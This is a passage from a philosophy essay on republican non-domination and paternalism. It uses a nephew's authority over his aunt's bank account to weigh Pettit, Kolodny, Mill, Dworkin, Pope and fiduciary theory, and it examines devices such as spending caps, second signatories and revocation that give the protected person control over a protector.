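Bryan is right about the missiles, but someone who cared only about probability would also want to take them away, since nobody could be sure the general's hobby would stay harmless. So the case does not settle whether unused power makes people unfree. The case is also less relevant to protectors, who are seldom remote. Daniel sees Ruth on Sundays, and she has to take him into account whenever she spends money.

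### Subordination

Niko Kolodny thinks republicans are right to object to certain relationships but give the wrong reason. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that these relationships are objectionable because they involve *subordination*, standing as another person's inferior in a social hierarchy. Pettit reports in his 2026 reply that Kolodny sees little point in complaining about a kind man just because there is "some counterfactual world in which he doesn't treat you well". Kolodny cares about how the two people actually relate to each other.

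On Kolodny's account, one person can be subordinate because someone has power over her, because she has less power than others over third parties, or because people give her less regard for no good reason. But a difference in power subordinates someone only when it enters into the relationship, which can happen in three ways:

1. The stronger person uses the power.
2. He endorses it, for example by welcoming it, accepting gifts meant to placate him, or wanting people to look up to him because of it.
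3. The weaker person submits, for example by fearing the power or feeling grateful that he does not use it.

Kolodny adds that such a difference is less objectionable when it is brief, limited to a few matters, easy to escape, or part of an otherwise equal relationship. For example, a friend who holds your car keys for an evening is not really your superior.

Pettit answers that this makes subordination too easy to end. As he reads Kolodny, the stronger party can end it by declining to use or endorse his power, but he cannot end domination that way. Pettit's example is Torvald and Nora, the couple in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, who live under laws that put the wife in her husband's power. Torvald could end Nora's subordination by being entirely well disposed towards her and perhaps regretting what the law allows him to do, but she would still have to hope that he stayed that way.

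Pettit also objects that if Nora could end her subordination by being defiant or indifferent, she would seem to have only herself to blame if she didn't. He would rather change the law, which can end domination however the couple feel about it. He compares legal protection to antibodies, which make someone immune just by being in the blood.

Pettit may overstate how easily a kind master like Torvald can end subordination under Kolodny's theory. If Nora's fear or gratitude is enough to make her subordinate, Torvald cannot end her subordination by himself. Even if he gave up every use of his power, she could still be grateful for his restraint.

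Suppose Daniel never touches Ruth's account, turns down her presents and tells her he wishes the bank had never authorized him. Ruth may well feel lucky to have such a nephew, and Kolodny counts that gratitude as a sign of submission. She might even feel more grateful because Daniel holds back.

Daniel's reason for keeping the authority also matters. If he wants it for emergencies, he does welcome having it, at least on those occasions, and Ruth's access to her money depends on what he considers an emergency. If he is determined never to use it, it does nothing to protect her. A protector who only holds back tends to end up in one of these two positions.

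Instead of only holding back, Daniel could ask the bank to cancel his authority, or to require Ruth's signature before it acts on his instructions, on terms he cannot undo alone. He would be choosing this out of good will, but afterwards Ruth would no longer depend on that good will lasting. The second signature would stop him from interfering without her consent, whereas a promise would only give him another reason not to interfere.

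Pettit draws the same distinction in response to Kolodny's account of the state. Kolodny says that officials need not be their fellow citizens' superiors if they use their power only for impersonal reasons, obey the rules they make, give everyone an equal opportunity to influence them, and answer to the public for what they do. Pettit points out that citizens could impose these conditions on officials, or officials could be expected to impose them on themselves. He finds signs that Kolodny means the second, such as a remark that equal influence can rest on people's disposition to respect it. In that case, officials could stop subordinating people just by choosing to behave well, and could start again just as easily.

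Kolodny can still argue that being someone's inferior is a separate injury, and often a worse one. A patronizing nephew could make Ruth feel that injury even if he had no power over the account. But to decide whether to leave Daniel in charge next year, she has to consider what he could do as well as how he treats her now.

### An agent that could not want to interfere

Pettit demands an external check because a will can change, and even a saint's could, though that is very unlikely. Suppose instead that a protector could never come to want to interfere with Ruth, whatever happened to it or to her. It still has the authority to stop her payments, and the bank would obey it. It is not clear that this protector has power over her in any sense that should trouble her.

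Ruth is not at the mercy of a will that cannot turn against her. One could object that the payment would stop if the agent wanted to stop it, which is how we recognize the power of an ordinary kind master. But an ordinary master could come to want that, and this agent cannot. Bryan limits the republican requirement in a similar way. He says that free people need protection against improbable changes, but not against possibilities so remote that human psychology would have to be substantially different.

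Pettit's exception for phobias also helps. Daniel's phobia makes him harmless because he cannot act on the wish to interfere, and an agent that cannot form the wish is no more able to interfere than he is. If Kramer's giant loathes interfering so much that she could not bring herself to do it, she resembles someone with a phobia and does not dominate the villagers. If she just has no inclination to interfere, she dominates them as a kind master does, even though she lives far away. We cannot tell which she is from her probability of interfering, which is effectively zero in both cases.

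This could explain why Price exempted God from his warnings about masters, and it bears on proposals to build an AI whose goals cannot change. But being incapable of malice is not enough. An agent that could never wish Ruth harm might still block the 80,000 for the restaurant because it wishes her well. It would then dominate her, just as Bob dominates Andrea if he keeps her key because he thinks she drinks too much. To avoid dominating Ruth, the agent would have to be incapable of wanting to overrule her, and then it could not protect her from her own choices.

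The agent's will would also have to actually be fixed. If the agent can revise its own character, it can come to want things that it cannot want now. If somebody else made it harmless and can reverse that, the agent may not dominate Ruth, but that person has power over her. If Ruth holds the only means of changing the agent, she already has an external check on it.

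## When protecting people from their own choices is justified

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to other people. Others may argue or plead with her, but they may not compel her for her own good. Mill would therefore not have objected to a protector that could not overrule Ruth. Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, points out that Mill's "one very simple principle" is really two. The first, which almost everyone accepts, is that preventing harm to others can justify force. The second is that a person's own good never can, and this would stop Daniel from using force to protect Ruth from her own choices.

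Mill gave an example that philosophers still use, in which a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought a passer-by could seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the man learns of the danger and still wants to cross, the passer-by must let him. Mill meant this only for adults in possession of their faculties, which excluded children and, notoriously, peoples he considered unready to govern themselves.

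### What counts as paternalism

Dworkin later gave a more exact definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry. One person acts paternalistically towards another if:

1. what he does, or omits to do, interferes with her liberty or autonomy,
2. he does it without her consent, and
3. he does it only because he believes it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good.

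"Without her consent" covers more than "against her will" because it includes cases where the person does not know what is happening. Daniel would meet this condition if he cancelled a payment and let Ruth think it had gone through.

The word "only" causes more trouble because people can have several reasons for interfering. Suppose Daniel blocks a payment partly to protect Ruth and partly to protect his inheritance. Under a strict reading of the definition, this is not paternalism, and Dworkin himself wonders whether the condition is too strong. Helmet laws can also be supported for different reasons. Legislators may have wanted them for motorcyclists' own good, but the Rhode Island Supreme Court upheld one because injured riders might become a burden on the public. In mixed cases, it seems best to ask whether the paternalistic reason would justify the interference by itself.

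Soft and hard paternalists disagree about when the passer-by may stop the man from crossing the bridge. Suppose the man speaks only Japanese and cannot understand the warning. A soft paternalist would hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows the bridge is unsafe. If he knows and wants to kill himself, the soft paternalist lets him go, while a hard paternalist thinks it may be right to stop him anyway.

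Weak and strong paternalists disagree about which kinds of mistake justify interfering. A weak paternalist would restrain a man who jumps out of a window expecting to float down, because he has chosen a bad means to his own ends. A strong paternalist would also correct people's ends, and might force a helmet on a motorcyclist who cares more about the wind in his hair than about his safety.

Someone can be both a weak paternalist and a hard one. For example, a smoker may know the risks and want to quit, but still buy cigarettes. Taking them away serves her own ends, but it also stops a choice she makes knowingly and, unless addiction compels her, voluntarily.

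Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, asks whose values the paternalist uses to decide that someone has made a mistake. His main example is Mr R., who is paralysed from the neck down after a riding accident and asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. Two years earlier, he had told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. A doctor who refuses the request because of that earlier statement is appealing to Mr R.'s own values. By contrast, a doctor who gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness because society thinks her religion is mistaken is imposing values that are not hers.

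Ben-Moshe is probably right that appealing to the patient's own values is easier to justify. But Mr R. may have changed his mind because he now knows what paralysis is like, which he could only imagine before. The doctor has to decide whether Mr R.'s earlier or present values are his real ones, and could easily choose whichever support the doctor's own view.

### What is wrong with it

Suppose Ruth decides to lend 20,000 to her friend Miriam, whose roof is leaking. Ruth has thought about it for a month and knows Miriam may never pay her back. Daniel thinks Ruth will regret the loan and blocks it.

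Mill would object mainly that Daniel will probably make Ruth worse off. She knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than he does, while outsiders must rely on generalizations that may be false or may not fit her case. Mill also thought that other people care much less about a person's well-being than that person does, except where there is a strong personal attachment. His argument therefore works better against officials than against a fond nephew. The judge James Fitzjames Stephen, a contemporary critic, replied that nobody had proved that most adults know their own interests so well that compulsion could never help them. Dworkin concludes that the argument from welfare supports only a presumption against paternalism. He thinks Mill's absolute ban depends on a further idea, that choosing how to live is valuable even when the choice is unwise.

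Joel Feinberg turned this idea into a right. In *Harm to Self* (1986) he argued that competent adults are sovereign over their own lives, and that their right to decide takes priority even over their own good. He thought this sovereignty was all or nothing, so Daniel would violate it by blocking a payment of 20 as well as one of 20,000. This right explains why Ruth can complain even if Miriam defaults and Daniel turns out to have been right, but it also rules out making a well-informed adult wear a seat belt for her own sake. According to Pope's *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism* (2002), Feinberg conceded in 1988 that a person's own good always counts for something, though rarely enough to justify force, which leaves open how much good would be enough.

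Other philosophers think the wrong lies in the paternalist's attitude. Seana Shiffrin argues in *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000) that a paternalist insults someone, even if he does her no harm, by substituting his judgement for hers on a matter that is properly hers to decide. Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), similarly holds that a paternalist acts on a low opinion of someone's ability to run her own life, and so fails to treat her as an equal. He thinks this can happen without any loss of liberty. For example, if Daniel refuses to lend Ruth money because he thinks she would waste it, he takes nothing from her, but she may still feel that he is treating her like a child.

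The insult explains why people resent even small interferences. It explains less about laws that apply to everyone, since a seat belt law isn't based on an opinion of Ruth in particular. Daniel's low opinion of Ruth might also be accurate, because she does sometimes pay the same bill twice. Shiffrin and Quong need to say why a competent adult can expect deference even in matters she handles badly.

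In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012), Daniel Groll argues that what someone wants done with her own life should normally settle the matter, and should not just be weighed with everything else that affects her welfare. Suppose Ruth's nephew lets the loan go through because he thinks a quarrel would upset her more than losing the money. Ruth gets what she wants, but her nephew has still disregarded the authority of her will, because he treated her decision as one fact about what would be good for her. He would have blocked the loan if she had been less easily upset. Dworkin's definition of paternalism requires interference, so it does not cover this case. But the case is close to what republicans object to in kind masters, since Ruth makes the loan only because her nephew allows it.

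### Consent, coercion and nudges

Dworkin's defence of paternalism starts with a case of real consent. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus knows that the Sirens' song will enchant him, so he orders his men to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he later begs them to let him go. The crew are therefore entitled to refuse him.

Few people give instructions like these, so Dworkin asks what fully rational people would agree to. He thinks that because they know they are sometimes ignorant, weak-willed or upset, they would take out "social insurance policies" against their own worst decisions. The policies would cover decisions that are dangerous, far-reaching and hard to reverse, and ones people tend to make when they cannot think clearly. For example, he thinks rational people would accept an enforced waiting period before suicide, but not an absolute ban. They would also put the burden of proof on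 the authorities and insist on the least restrictive alternative, even an expensive one.

In a more ordinary example, Dworkin admits that he neglects to fasten his seat belt, though he has weighed the risk in roughly the same way as people who fasten theirs. A law that made him buckle up would therefore not impose anyone else's values on him.

The problem with this argument is that nobody actually took out the policy. Odysseus told his crew what to do, but Daniel can only appeal to what he imagines a more rational Ruth would have said. Imagined consent does not give him authority the way real consent does. At most, it is a way to ask whether the interference is reasonable.

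Sarah Conly does not require consent at all. In *Against Autonomy* (2012), she argues that people make predictable errors in reasoning that often defeat their own goals, and that the state should force them to do better when the benefits outweigh the costs. She would ban cigarettes, for example, because most smokers would rather live longer. Her argument is good when many people make the same mistake about how to get something they all want. It does not help Daniel much, because Ruth wants to help Miriam and the loan will do that.

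Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein prefer to "nudge" people, which means changing how choices are presented without forbidding any option or making it much more expensive. An employer might enrol workers in a pension plan automatically and let them opt out. Ruth's bank could delay every payment over 10,000 by a day unless she clicked a button to waive the delay.

Critics object that nudges often work because people fail to notice them, or because they exploit bad reasoning, such as the tendency to stick with the default. But nudges don't always need to go unnoticed. In an experiment on end-of-life care by George Loewenstein and colleagues, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a default worked just as well when the researchers told people about it. The objection about bad reasoning is harder to answer, because a default that works through inertia does not make people any less prone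 to it.

Nudging may not be paternalism. Ruth keeps every option she had, so on Dworkin's definition the bank may not have interfered with her. Nudges are often a good alternative to force, but a failed nudge doesn't justify force. If Ruth waives the delay and still wants to make the loan, Daniel has to let it through or block it.

### Pope's conditions

Pope argues that hard paternalism is justified if and only if it meets seven conditions:

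1. There is strong evidence that the other six conditions hold.
2. The aim is to protect the person from significant harm.
3. She has only a weak interest in being free to do what the paternalist would stop, or a strong but irrational one.
4. No morally preferable, less restrictive alternative is available.
5. The interference is very likely to work.
6. The harm it prevents outweighs the harm it causes.
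7. It restricts her no more than necessary.

Pope demands strong evidence partly because people have often passed off other motives as concern. American courts, for example, once defended keeping women out of the legal profession by claiming they were too timid and delicate for it. When the evidence is unclear, Pope would leave people alone. Daniel may inherit whatever Ruth does not give away, so he should need more than a bad feeling about Miriam before he intervenes.

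The harm condition excludes forcing benefits on people, so Daniel could not make Ruth move her savings to an account that pays more interest. For Pope, a harm is significant if it takes someone below a tolerable minimum in something central to her life, or in something nearly everyone needs, such as health or basic financial security. His example is a man about to spend the life savings meant to provide for his family on a gimmick from a television infomercial. A modest bet at the racetrack does not qualify. Ruth will still have 280,000 if Miriam never pays her back, so Daniel's block would fail this condition even if he were certain that Miriam would default.

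Next, Pope asks how much the choice matters to the person making it. Seat belt laws are easier to justify on this count because hardly anyone cares deeply about not wearing a seat belt. But climbing is often central to a mountaineer's life, and a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood may be acting on her deepest convictions. Pope would leave both alone, despite the danger. He would, however, let a psychiatrist lie to a patient who has plucked out his eye and cut off his hand for religious reasons, if the truth would lead the patient to maim himself further. He thinks this patient, unlike the Witness, has no rational basis for his belief.

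This distinction is shaky. The patient can quote the Gospels on plucking out an eye that causes you to sin, and Pope has to reply that scholars don't take the verse literally. That seems to make a person's freedom of conscience depend on how many respectable people agree with her. Ruth's case is easier, because many people care about helping old friends and it isn't irrational for her to risk money she can spare to do it.

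Daniel also has alternatives to blocking the loan, such as explaining his worries, suggesting a written repayment schedule, or asking whether Miriam can offer security. Pope would require him to try measures like these before using force.

If Ruth can get money another way, such as from another account or by selling something, Daniel may insult her with the block and still not save the money.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that Miriam never repays anything. The expected loss is 0.3 × 20,000, or 6,000, which is 2% of Ruth's savings. The block would leave Miriam with a leaking roof, embarrass Ruth in front of her friend, and probably make her trust Daniel less. These harms are hard to quantify, but they seem worse than an expected loss of 6,000.

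Finally, even if blocking the loan met every other condition, Daniel would have to choose the mildest version that would work. He could not justify stopping the payment permanently if holding it for a week would be enough.

So Daniel should let the loan through. He would have a much better case for interfering if Ruth wanted to put all 300,000 into the infomercial gimmick on a whim and would not listen to anyone. Pope's conditions are demanding, but they allow some substantial interference. For example, he accepts that they would justify banning cigarettes.

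These conditions do not settle who should have the power to interfere. Pope applies them to doctors, spouses and states, and deliberately leaves aside how to design the institutions that would use them. If Daniel alone decides whether he has met the conditions, Ruth is still at his mercy, even when he applies them perfectly.

### Separating the act from the power

Paternalism and domination can each occur without the other, as four versions of Daniel's case show.

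| | Ruth does not control Daniel's power | Ruth controls Daniel's power |
|---|---|---|
| **He acts paternalistically** | He blocks the loan for her own good, and nobody can overrule him | He holds the loan for a week despite her protests, under a standing instruction that she gave him and can change with a week's notice |
| **He does not** | He lets every payment through for ten years, though he could have stopped any of them | He tells her the loan is unwise, and she makes it anyway |

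If Daniel stops Ruth from buying the gimmick, he may be doing the right thing but using a power he should not have. Ruth could be glad he stopped her and still want someone to be able to overrule him next time.

Pettit treats the well-meaning paternalist as a clear example of a dominator. Bob would be one if he kept Andrea's key on his own judgement. The week's delay is a counterexample if it counts as paternalism. Daniel interferes for Ruth's own good while she objects, but he is following her earlier instruction, as Odysseus's crew followed his.

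One could reply that Ruth's earlier instruction counts as consent, so the delay is not paternalism. This reply preserves Pettit's claim, but only by restricting it to interference the person has not authorized. Either way, interfering for someone's own good does not dominate her if she controls the terms of the interference.

Authorization does not always give Ruth that control. If she tells Daniel to block whatever he considers foolish, and she cannot withdraw that permission, her savings depend on his opinion just as they did before. Pettit makes a similar point about people who agree to become slaves.

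Richter (2021) goes further in *¿Cuán paternalista es el republicanismo?*, arguing that republicans should accept a good deal of paternalism that nobody has specifically authorized. She relies on Pettit's 1997 account, on which interference does not dominate people if it serves their interests and they can contest it. Her example is Argentina's rule that criminal defendants must normally have a lawyer, whether or not they want one. A sound legal defence is in the defendant's interest, and he can ask the court to let him represent himself, so Richter concludes that the rule does not dominate him. The interference must also be an effective way of preventing the harm, so good intentions alone would not be enough.

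Being able to contest a decision may still not give someone much control. The Argentine court will let a defendant represent himself only if this neither weakens his defence nor disrupts the trial. If he admits he would do worse without a lawyer but wants to speak for himself anyway, his request is bound to be refused. Suppose Ruth could appeal to a judge who asked only whether the loan was financially wise. The judge would hear her, but could overrule her considered choice for the same reason Daniel did. A republican who thinks people should control the power over them, as Pettit now does, should want more than a right to contest decisions. The defendant may have some control over the law as a voter, but Ruth has no vote on what Daniel does.

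Interference can have drawbacks for people even when it does not dominate them. On Pettit's view, coercion under laws that citizens properly control does not make them unfree. Beaumont agrees with Mill that even legitimate coercion can reduce someone's freedom of choice, though it leaves her a free person. His examples are would-be tyrants who lose the freedom to oppress others, but the point also applies to the week's delay. Ruth has no master because she set the terms herself, but the delay leaves Miriam's roof leaking for another week.

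### How protectors affect people's judgement

Most of these theories treat Ruth's ability to decide as a fact about her that Daniel has to find out before he acts. Christman (2014) objects in *Relational Autonomy and the Social Dynamics of Paternalism* that such theories ignore the relationship between the two people. The protector's behavior can affect whether the other person can decide for herself.

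Christman's example is Irina, a young woman who has just escaped from forced prostitution in a foreign country and may go back to the brothel. An aid worker has to decide whether to stop her. On the usual approach, the worker checks whether Irina is autonomous and leaves her alone if she is. But Irina is only beginning to trust her own judgement again. If the worker is condescending, she may lose that trust and no longer count as autonomous, and the worker would then have permission to overrule her. Leaving her to cope alone could have the same effect. Christman concludes that the worker has a duty to talk through the options with her and take her views seriously.

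Some philosophers think that this kind of recognition is part of autonomy itself. Christman claims more modestly that many people need it to become or stay autonomous, and that how much they need varies. He points out that a runaway slave can show great independence of mind among people who regard her as less than human, perhaps because she remembers a community that respected her. The modest claim is more plausible, and it still raises a problem for soft paternalism.

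Daniel might sigh whenever Ruth mentions money and check her sums without being asked, until she hesitates over decisions she used to make easily. If he then blocks a loan because she seems confused, he can honestly call himself a soft paternalist. A court assessing her mental capacity might agree that she is confused without learning that he helped cause it.

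## Giving the protected party control over the protector

While her judgement is good, Ruth can decide in advance when she will count as too confused to handle her own money, rather than leaving that to Daniel or a court. She can also set limits on what Daniel may do. Andrea similarly controls Bob's power over her when she has him keep the key to her alcohol cupboard and return it only after a day's notice. Dzoba, in *Guarding Against Imperium*, traces this idea of "counter-control" to work that Pettit published in 2008 and 2012, partly in answer to liberal critics.

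Bob would dominate Andrea if he made her wait a day for her key on his own judgement, whether out of kindness or, in a version that Simpson adds, because she irritates him and he likes to see her frustrated. She gets her key equally late in every version, but if she changed her mind and asked for a twelve-hour wait, only the Bob who follows her instructions would switch. Bob's motive matters less than who sets the terms, so he would not dominate Andrea if he enjoyed making her wait but had to shorten the wait when she told him to.

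Her instruction works partly because it gives Bob control over only her cupboard. If the same key opened her front door, he could lock her in. It also works because she can revoke the arrangement with a day's notice. Without that delay, the arrangement would not stop her drinking tonight, but a year's delay would leave Bob in charge of her cupboard for a year.

In Simpson's version, Bob only promises to return the key, and a promise is not an external check. Andrea is safe because she owns the cupboard and can call a locksmith. Ruth cannot call a locksmith to open a bank account, so she needs other ways to hold Daniel to her terms.

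### Whether people can consent to being dominated

The simplest way to give Ruth control over Daniel is to require her consent before he starts. If she signs the bank's form, she cannot complain that he took over her affairs uninvited. But the form records only what she wanted on the day she signed it, and it gives her no control over him afterwards unless she can withdraw her consent.

People who consent to being dominated are still dominated. Someone who asks a friend to tie her up still cannot move her arms. She may have no complaint against the friend, at least until she asks him to untie her and he refuses. Rees and Ichikawa similarly argue in *The limits of consent* that when two people in a relationship have unequal power, one can wrong the other even though both agreed.

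Some philosophers have denied that anyone can contract to become a slave. One argument is that a contract puts duties on both sides, and a master has none towards his slave. A post on OUPblog gives a counterexample in which a customer pays a courier in advance. He then owes her nothing more under the contract, but she still has to deliver his parcel. Rousseau, and perhaps Kant, had a better argument, that people who give up their freedom also give up their moral responsibility, so a slave could not have a duty to keep the bargain. If that is right, a slave does nothing wrong by running away, but he still isn't free, because the master can catch him.

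Consent also means little when people can refuse any particular master but must accept one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a nineteenth-century labour journal's complaint that "the worker cannot produce without giving himself a boss, or master".

Andrea might want to bind herself more tightly by telling Bob never to give the key back. But if he might still return it once he thinks she is ready, she depends on his opinion of her. If he throws the key into the sea instead, she may regret it, but nobody will have that power over her.

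### Limiting, challenging and leaving a protector

Pettit distinguishes measures that disarm government officials from measures that arm the public against them. The distinction is also useful for protectors smaller than a government.

Limiting the scope and duration of Daniel's authority reduces his power over Ruth. If he has no say over her weekly shopping, she can shop without thinking about him. If his authority lapses every December unless she renews it, it can end without her noticing that something is wrong or working up the courage to dismiss him. But fraudsters aren't bound by these limits, and may ask for small sums or call in January when Ruth has forgotten to renew. Renewal can also become a habit, in which case the time limit does very little to restrict Daniel.

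A right to challenge Daniel's decisions gives Ruth some power over him. She can use it only if she knows what he has done, which is why Pettit wants citizens to have independent media and a reliable statistics office as well as courts. For Ruth, it might be enough if the bank sent statements directly to her. But appeals take time and money. If Daniel blocks her deposit on a flat and a judge reverses him three months later, the flat will have gone to someone else. If he has misused 5,000 and a lawyer would charge 8,000 to recover it, her right to sue does little to protect her.

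The protected party can also be given the right to leave. Pettit counts the right to file for divorce and the right to strike among the powers that laws can give people to protect themselves. *Withdrawing Consent*, an article on women in nineteenth-century America, argues that people escape domination more easily when they can choose among several overlapping systems of governance. A right to leave affects protectors even if nobody uses it, because they know they could lose the people they protect.

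The right to leave does much less for people with nowhere to go. As Pettit notes, a state can let its citizens out, but it may be unable to make any other state let them in. Leaving a protector also means going without protection, at least for a while. The people who need protection most would be harmed most by losing it, so their threats to leave are the least credible.

### Adding other people

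If Daniel can stop a payment only when a second person agrees, neither of them alone can interfere with Ruth. How much this helps depends on who the second person is. Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom can interfere with him together. One is ready to do so, and the other two refuse. The slave has to keep both of those two happy, because if either changes his mind, he can join the first master in interfering.

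Simpson thinks the masters would dominate him even if all three were benevolent. Pettit thinks they would do so only if they were already in a position to act together. He gives the example of a café full of hostile racists. Any customer there could order a newcomer out and know that the others would back him up, so together they dominate the newcomer without having planned it. Similarly, if Daniel's co-signatory is a brother who also expects to inherit, and each knows that the other will sign whatever he is given, Ruth is hardly better off than she was with Daniel alone. Two independent signatories protect her better from abuse, but they may not agree in time to stop a fraud.

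An outside reviewer, such as an accountant who went through Daniel's decisions every quarter, could catch things that Ruth had missed or forgotten and so would never have challenged. But he would review decisions only after Daniel had made them, and would see only what was in the records. If Daniel chose and paid him, the accountant would also have a reason to be lenient.

### When the strong tie their own hands

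Sometimes the stronger party wants to give up its power but can't. Pettit's interviewer at Persuasion brings up Mill, who wanted to renounce the rights English law gave him over his wife, which the law did not allow. Before he married Harriet Taylor in 1851, he wrote a statement protesting those rights and promising never to use them. There is no reason to doubt that he meant it, but he still had the rights, so she had to rely on his promise.

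Rulers with nobody above them have the same difficulty. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that a sovereign cannot bind himself by his own laws, because anyone who can bind himself can also release himself. To set a limit that it cannot later revoke, a protector must either destroy the means of interfering or give somebody else the power to lift the limit.

An irrevocable limit still constrains a protector that later becomes hostile, but it can't be lifted even when everyone would be better off without it. For example, if Odysseus's ship had caught fire while he was tied to the mast near the Sirens, he would have wanted his crew to be able to untie him.

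A protector who designs his own limits may also choose ones that suit him. Daniel could permanently give up any say over payments below 100, and be praised for it, while keeping control of everything that matters to Ruth. She would be safe from him in small payments but have no more control over the rest than before.

### Power held in trust

The law can also require Daniel to serve Ruth's interests by treating him as a fiduciary. Criddle and Fox-Decent (2016), in *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory*, apply this idea to public authority. They think a state acts legitimately only if its actions can be interpreted as taken in the name of, or on behalf of, everyone subject to its power. They also claim that a fiduciary relationship allows one party to hold power over another without dominating them. The power-holder must give due regard to the beneficiary's best interests, take her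 views into account, and be ready to explain how his decisions serve her.

Some fiduciary rules are strict. Daniel would break the no-conflict rule if he bought Ruth's car for himself without her consent, even at a fair price and with good intentions. Under the no-profit rule, he would have to give her any unauthorized commission a broker paid him for moving her savings.

In *Fiduciary Political Theory*, Leib and Galoob argue that a fiduciary must not only behave well but also deliberate properly, act for the right reasons, and keep looking out for changes in the beneficiary's interests. They imagine a surgeon who has botched every operation of a certain kind. This time she guesses which tendon to cut and happens to guess right. They think that if fiduciary norms applied to her, she would have violated them even if the patient came to no harm. A fiduciary who looks after someone only because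 they share a demanding religion is loyal to the religion rather than to that person. Their third case is a malaria researcher who could easily check a patient's sample for another parasite, but doesn't because she would have to treat it if she found it.

They conclude that fiduciary theory suits judges, may or may not suit administrative agencies, and probably does not suit international law, which they say governs how states behave, not why. Criddle and Fox-Decent reply that a fiduciary's motives don't matter in private law either. He may act out of fear of a lawsuit or hope of heaven, as long as he gives due regard to the beneficiary. The law can make him give reasons and let independent reviewers test them, but it cannot force him to be virtuous. They add that international law does sometimes examine how states decide. In *Agiza v. Sweden*, the UN Committee Against Torture held that a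 state can break the Convention Against Torture by deporting someone who would face a serious risk of torture, even if nobody tortures him.

Criddle and Fox-Decent have the stronger argument about motives, at least if the aim is to avoid domination. Ruth cannot see Daniel's motives, and even good ones could change at any time. But the malaria case shows why forbidding Daniel from harming her is not enough. He also needs a duty to check whether she is all right, which a court can enforce by asking what he checked and when.

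Even with all these duties, Daniel could hear Ruth out about the restaurant and still overrule her, like the judge who asked only whether her loan was financially wise. States have a further problem. The legal scholar Seth Davis, quoted by Leib and Galoob, objects that a trustee serves a definite group of people with identifiable interests, and that public law has no real equivalent.

If nobody enforces a duty, other people can still criticize Daniel for breaching it, but the duty is no more of a check than Mill's promise was. Criddle and Fox-Decent seem to assume this too, since they stress that legal fiduciaries always act under a threat of coercion.

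The harder case is a duty that a public official can enforce but Ruth cannot. Republicans disagree about whether that is enough, but Lovett and Pettit report wide agreement that the protection must hold even if her own wishes change, not only if the protector's do. An official who intervenes only when Daniel has blocked something sensible fails this test, because he would not help Ruth if she wanted something foolish. An official who had to act on every complaint would pass, but then Ruth could in effect enforce the duty herself.

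### Redesigning Daniel's authority

Ruth can combine several of these devices. Daniel can currently pay out all 300,000 and permanently block any of her payments. Suppose she makes four changes, one after another, and the bank enforces each. A "large" payment is one that takes her spending above 1,000 in a week.

| Change | What Daniel can still do alone | What gets past him |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pay out 300,000; stop any payment for good | Only what he misses |
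| Spending cap | Pay out 500 a month; stop large payments for good | Frauds that stay under 1,000 a week |
| Notice | The same, but he must object within three days and give reasons | Large frauds while he is out of reach |
| Second signature | Pay out 500 a month; delay large payments for three days | Frauds that only he recognizes |
| Revocation at a week's notice | The same, until Ruth dismisses him | Anything Ruth insists on for a week |

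The cap reduces what Daniel could take in a year from 300,000 to 6,000, and it lets Ruth pay for her taxis and lunches without his permission. But a patient fraudster could get 52,000 out of her in a year, and Daniel could not stop any of the payments. He also could not pay for a 4,000 boiler repair while she was in hospital.

With the second change, the bank notifies Daniel of each large payment, waits three days, and then sends the money unless he has objected in writing. He can no longer hold up a payment without explanation, and Ruth can read his reasons and dispute them. But legitimate payments are also delayed by three days, and a fraudster will get the money if Daniel is away on a walking holiday and doesn't object in time.

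For the second signature, Ruth picks her friend Helen, a retired accountant who will inherit nothing. Daniel's objection lapses after the three days unless Helen signs it. Suppose Daniel and Helen each independently recognize four frauds in five. Daniel alone would have stopped 80 frauds in 100. Now both must recognize a fraud to stop it, so they stop 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 in 100. If either could block a payment alone, they would stop 96, but Ruth would then have to stay on good terms with both of them.

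Daniel and Helen could still agree to block the restaurant for good, so Ruth also keeps the right to dismiss either of them by letter, with a week's notice. If the letter took effect at once, a caller posing as the bank's fraud department could get her to write it. A longer notice period would give her more time to realize he was lying, but it would also give Daniel and Helen more power, since a year's notice would let them keep her out of the restaurant for a year.

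With a week's notice, they can delay the 80,000 by a week at most. That is long enough to stop a caller who needs her to panic, but not a man who spends six months persuading her that he loves her. If she still wants to send him the money after a week, the bank will send it.

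## Who controls those who check the protector

Ruth's limits on Daniel work only if the bank enforces them. If it ignored her letter dismissing him, she could go to court, and the court could fine the bank and send bailiffs to collect. But a state that can do this to a bank can also freeze Ruth's account, take her house or put her in prison, so she has stopped depending on her nephew by depending on the state, which is far stronger.

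Republicans call domination by private parties, such as Daniel or the bank, *dominium*, and domination by the state *imperium*. Pettit proposes that the state protect people from dominium through the law, and that the people protect themselves from imperium by controlling the state.

In his 2026 paper, Pettit distinguishes several ways a state could dominate its citizens. It could fence them in, which a constitution can forbid. It could single out people it dislikes, which is harder if the courts are independent and like cases must be treated alike. Even a state that did neither could impose whatever laws it liked on everyone, so citizens also need elections and the right to challenge decisions through the courts, the media and protest.

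Ruth cannot expect to get her way every time. Pettit asks only that citizens have enough control, shared equally enough, that the losers can put a decision down to bad luck. If the government builds a prison behind her house, she should have good reason to think a properly working system would have put it there even if no official had anything against her.

An equal share of influence is worth little if the state can withdraw it at will. So citizens must also be ready to resist, through protest, civil disobedience and in the last resort revolution, and the government must be wary of provoking them. Simpson points out that this readiness contributes so much to citizens' control that Pettit's theory does not strictly need elections. A state might infer what people want from their internet searches, give everyone's wishes equal weight, and act on the result. If its citizens would rise up as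 soon as it stopped doing this, they would control it under Pettit's theory, even without voting.

Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that anyone who could judge and punish the sovereign would be a new sovereign, who would need a third to punish him, "and so continually without end". He therefore preferred to leave the sovereign unchecked. In return, subjects get protection, and they owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can provide it. If a king loses a war and can no longer defend them, they may submit to the conqueror.

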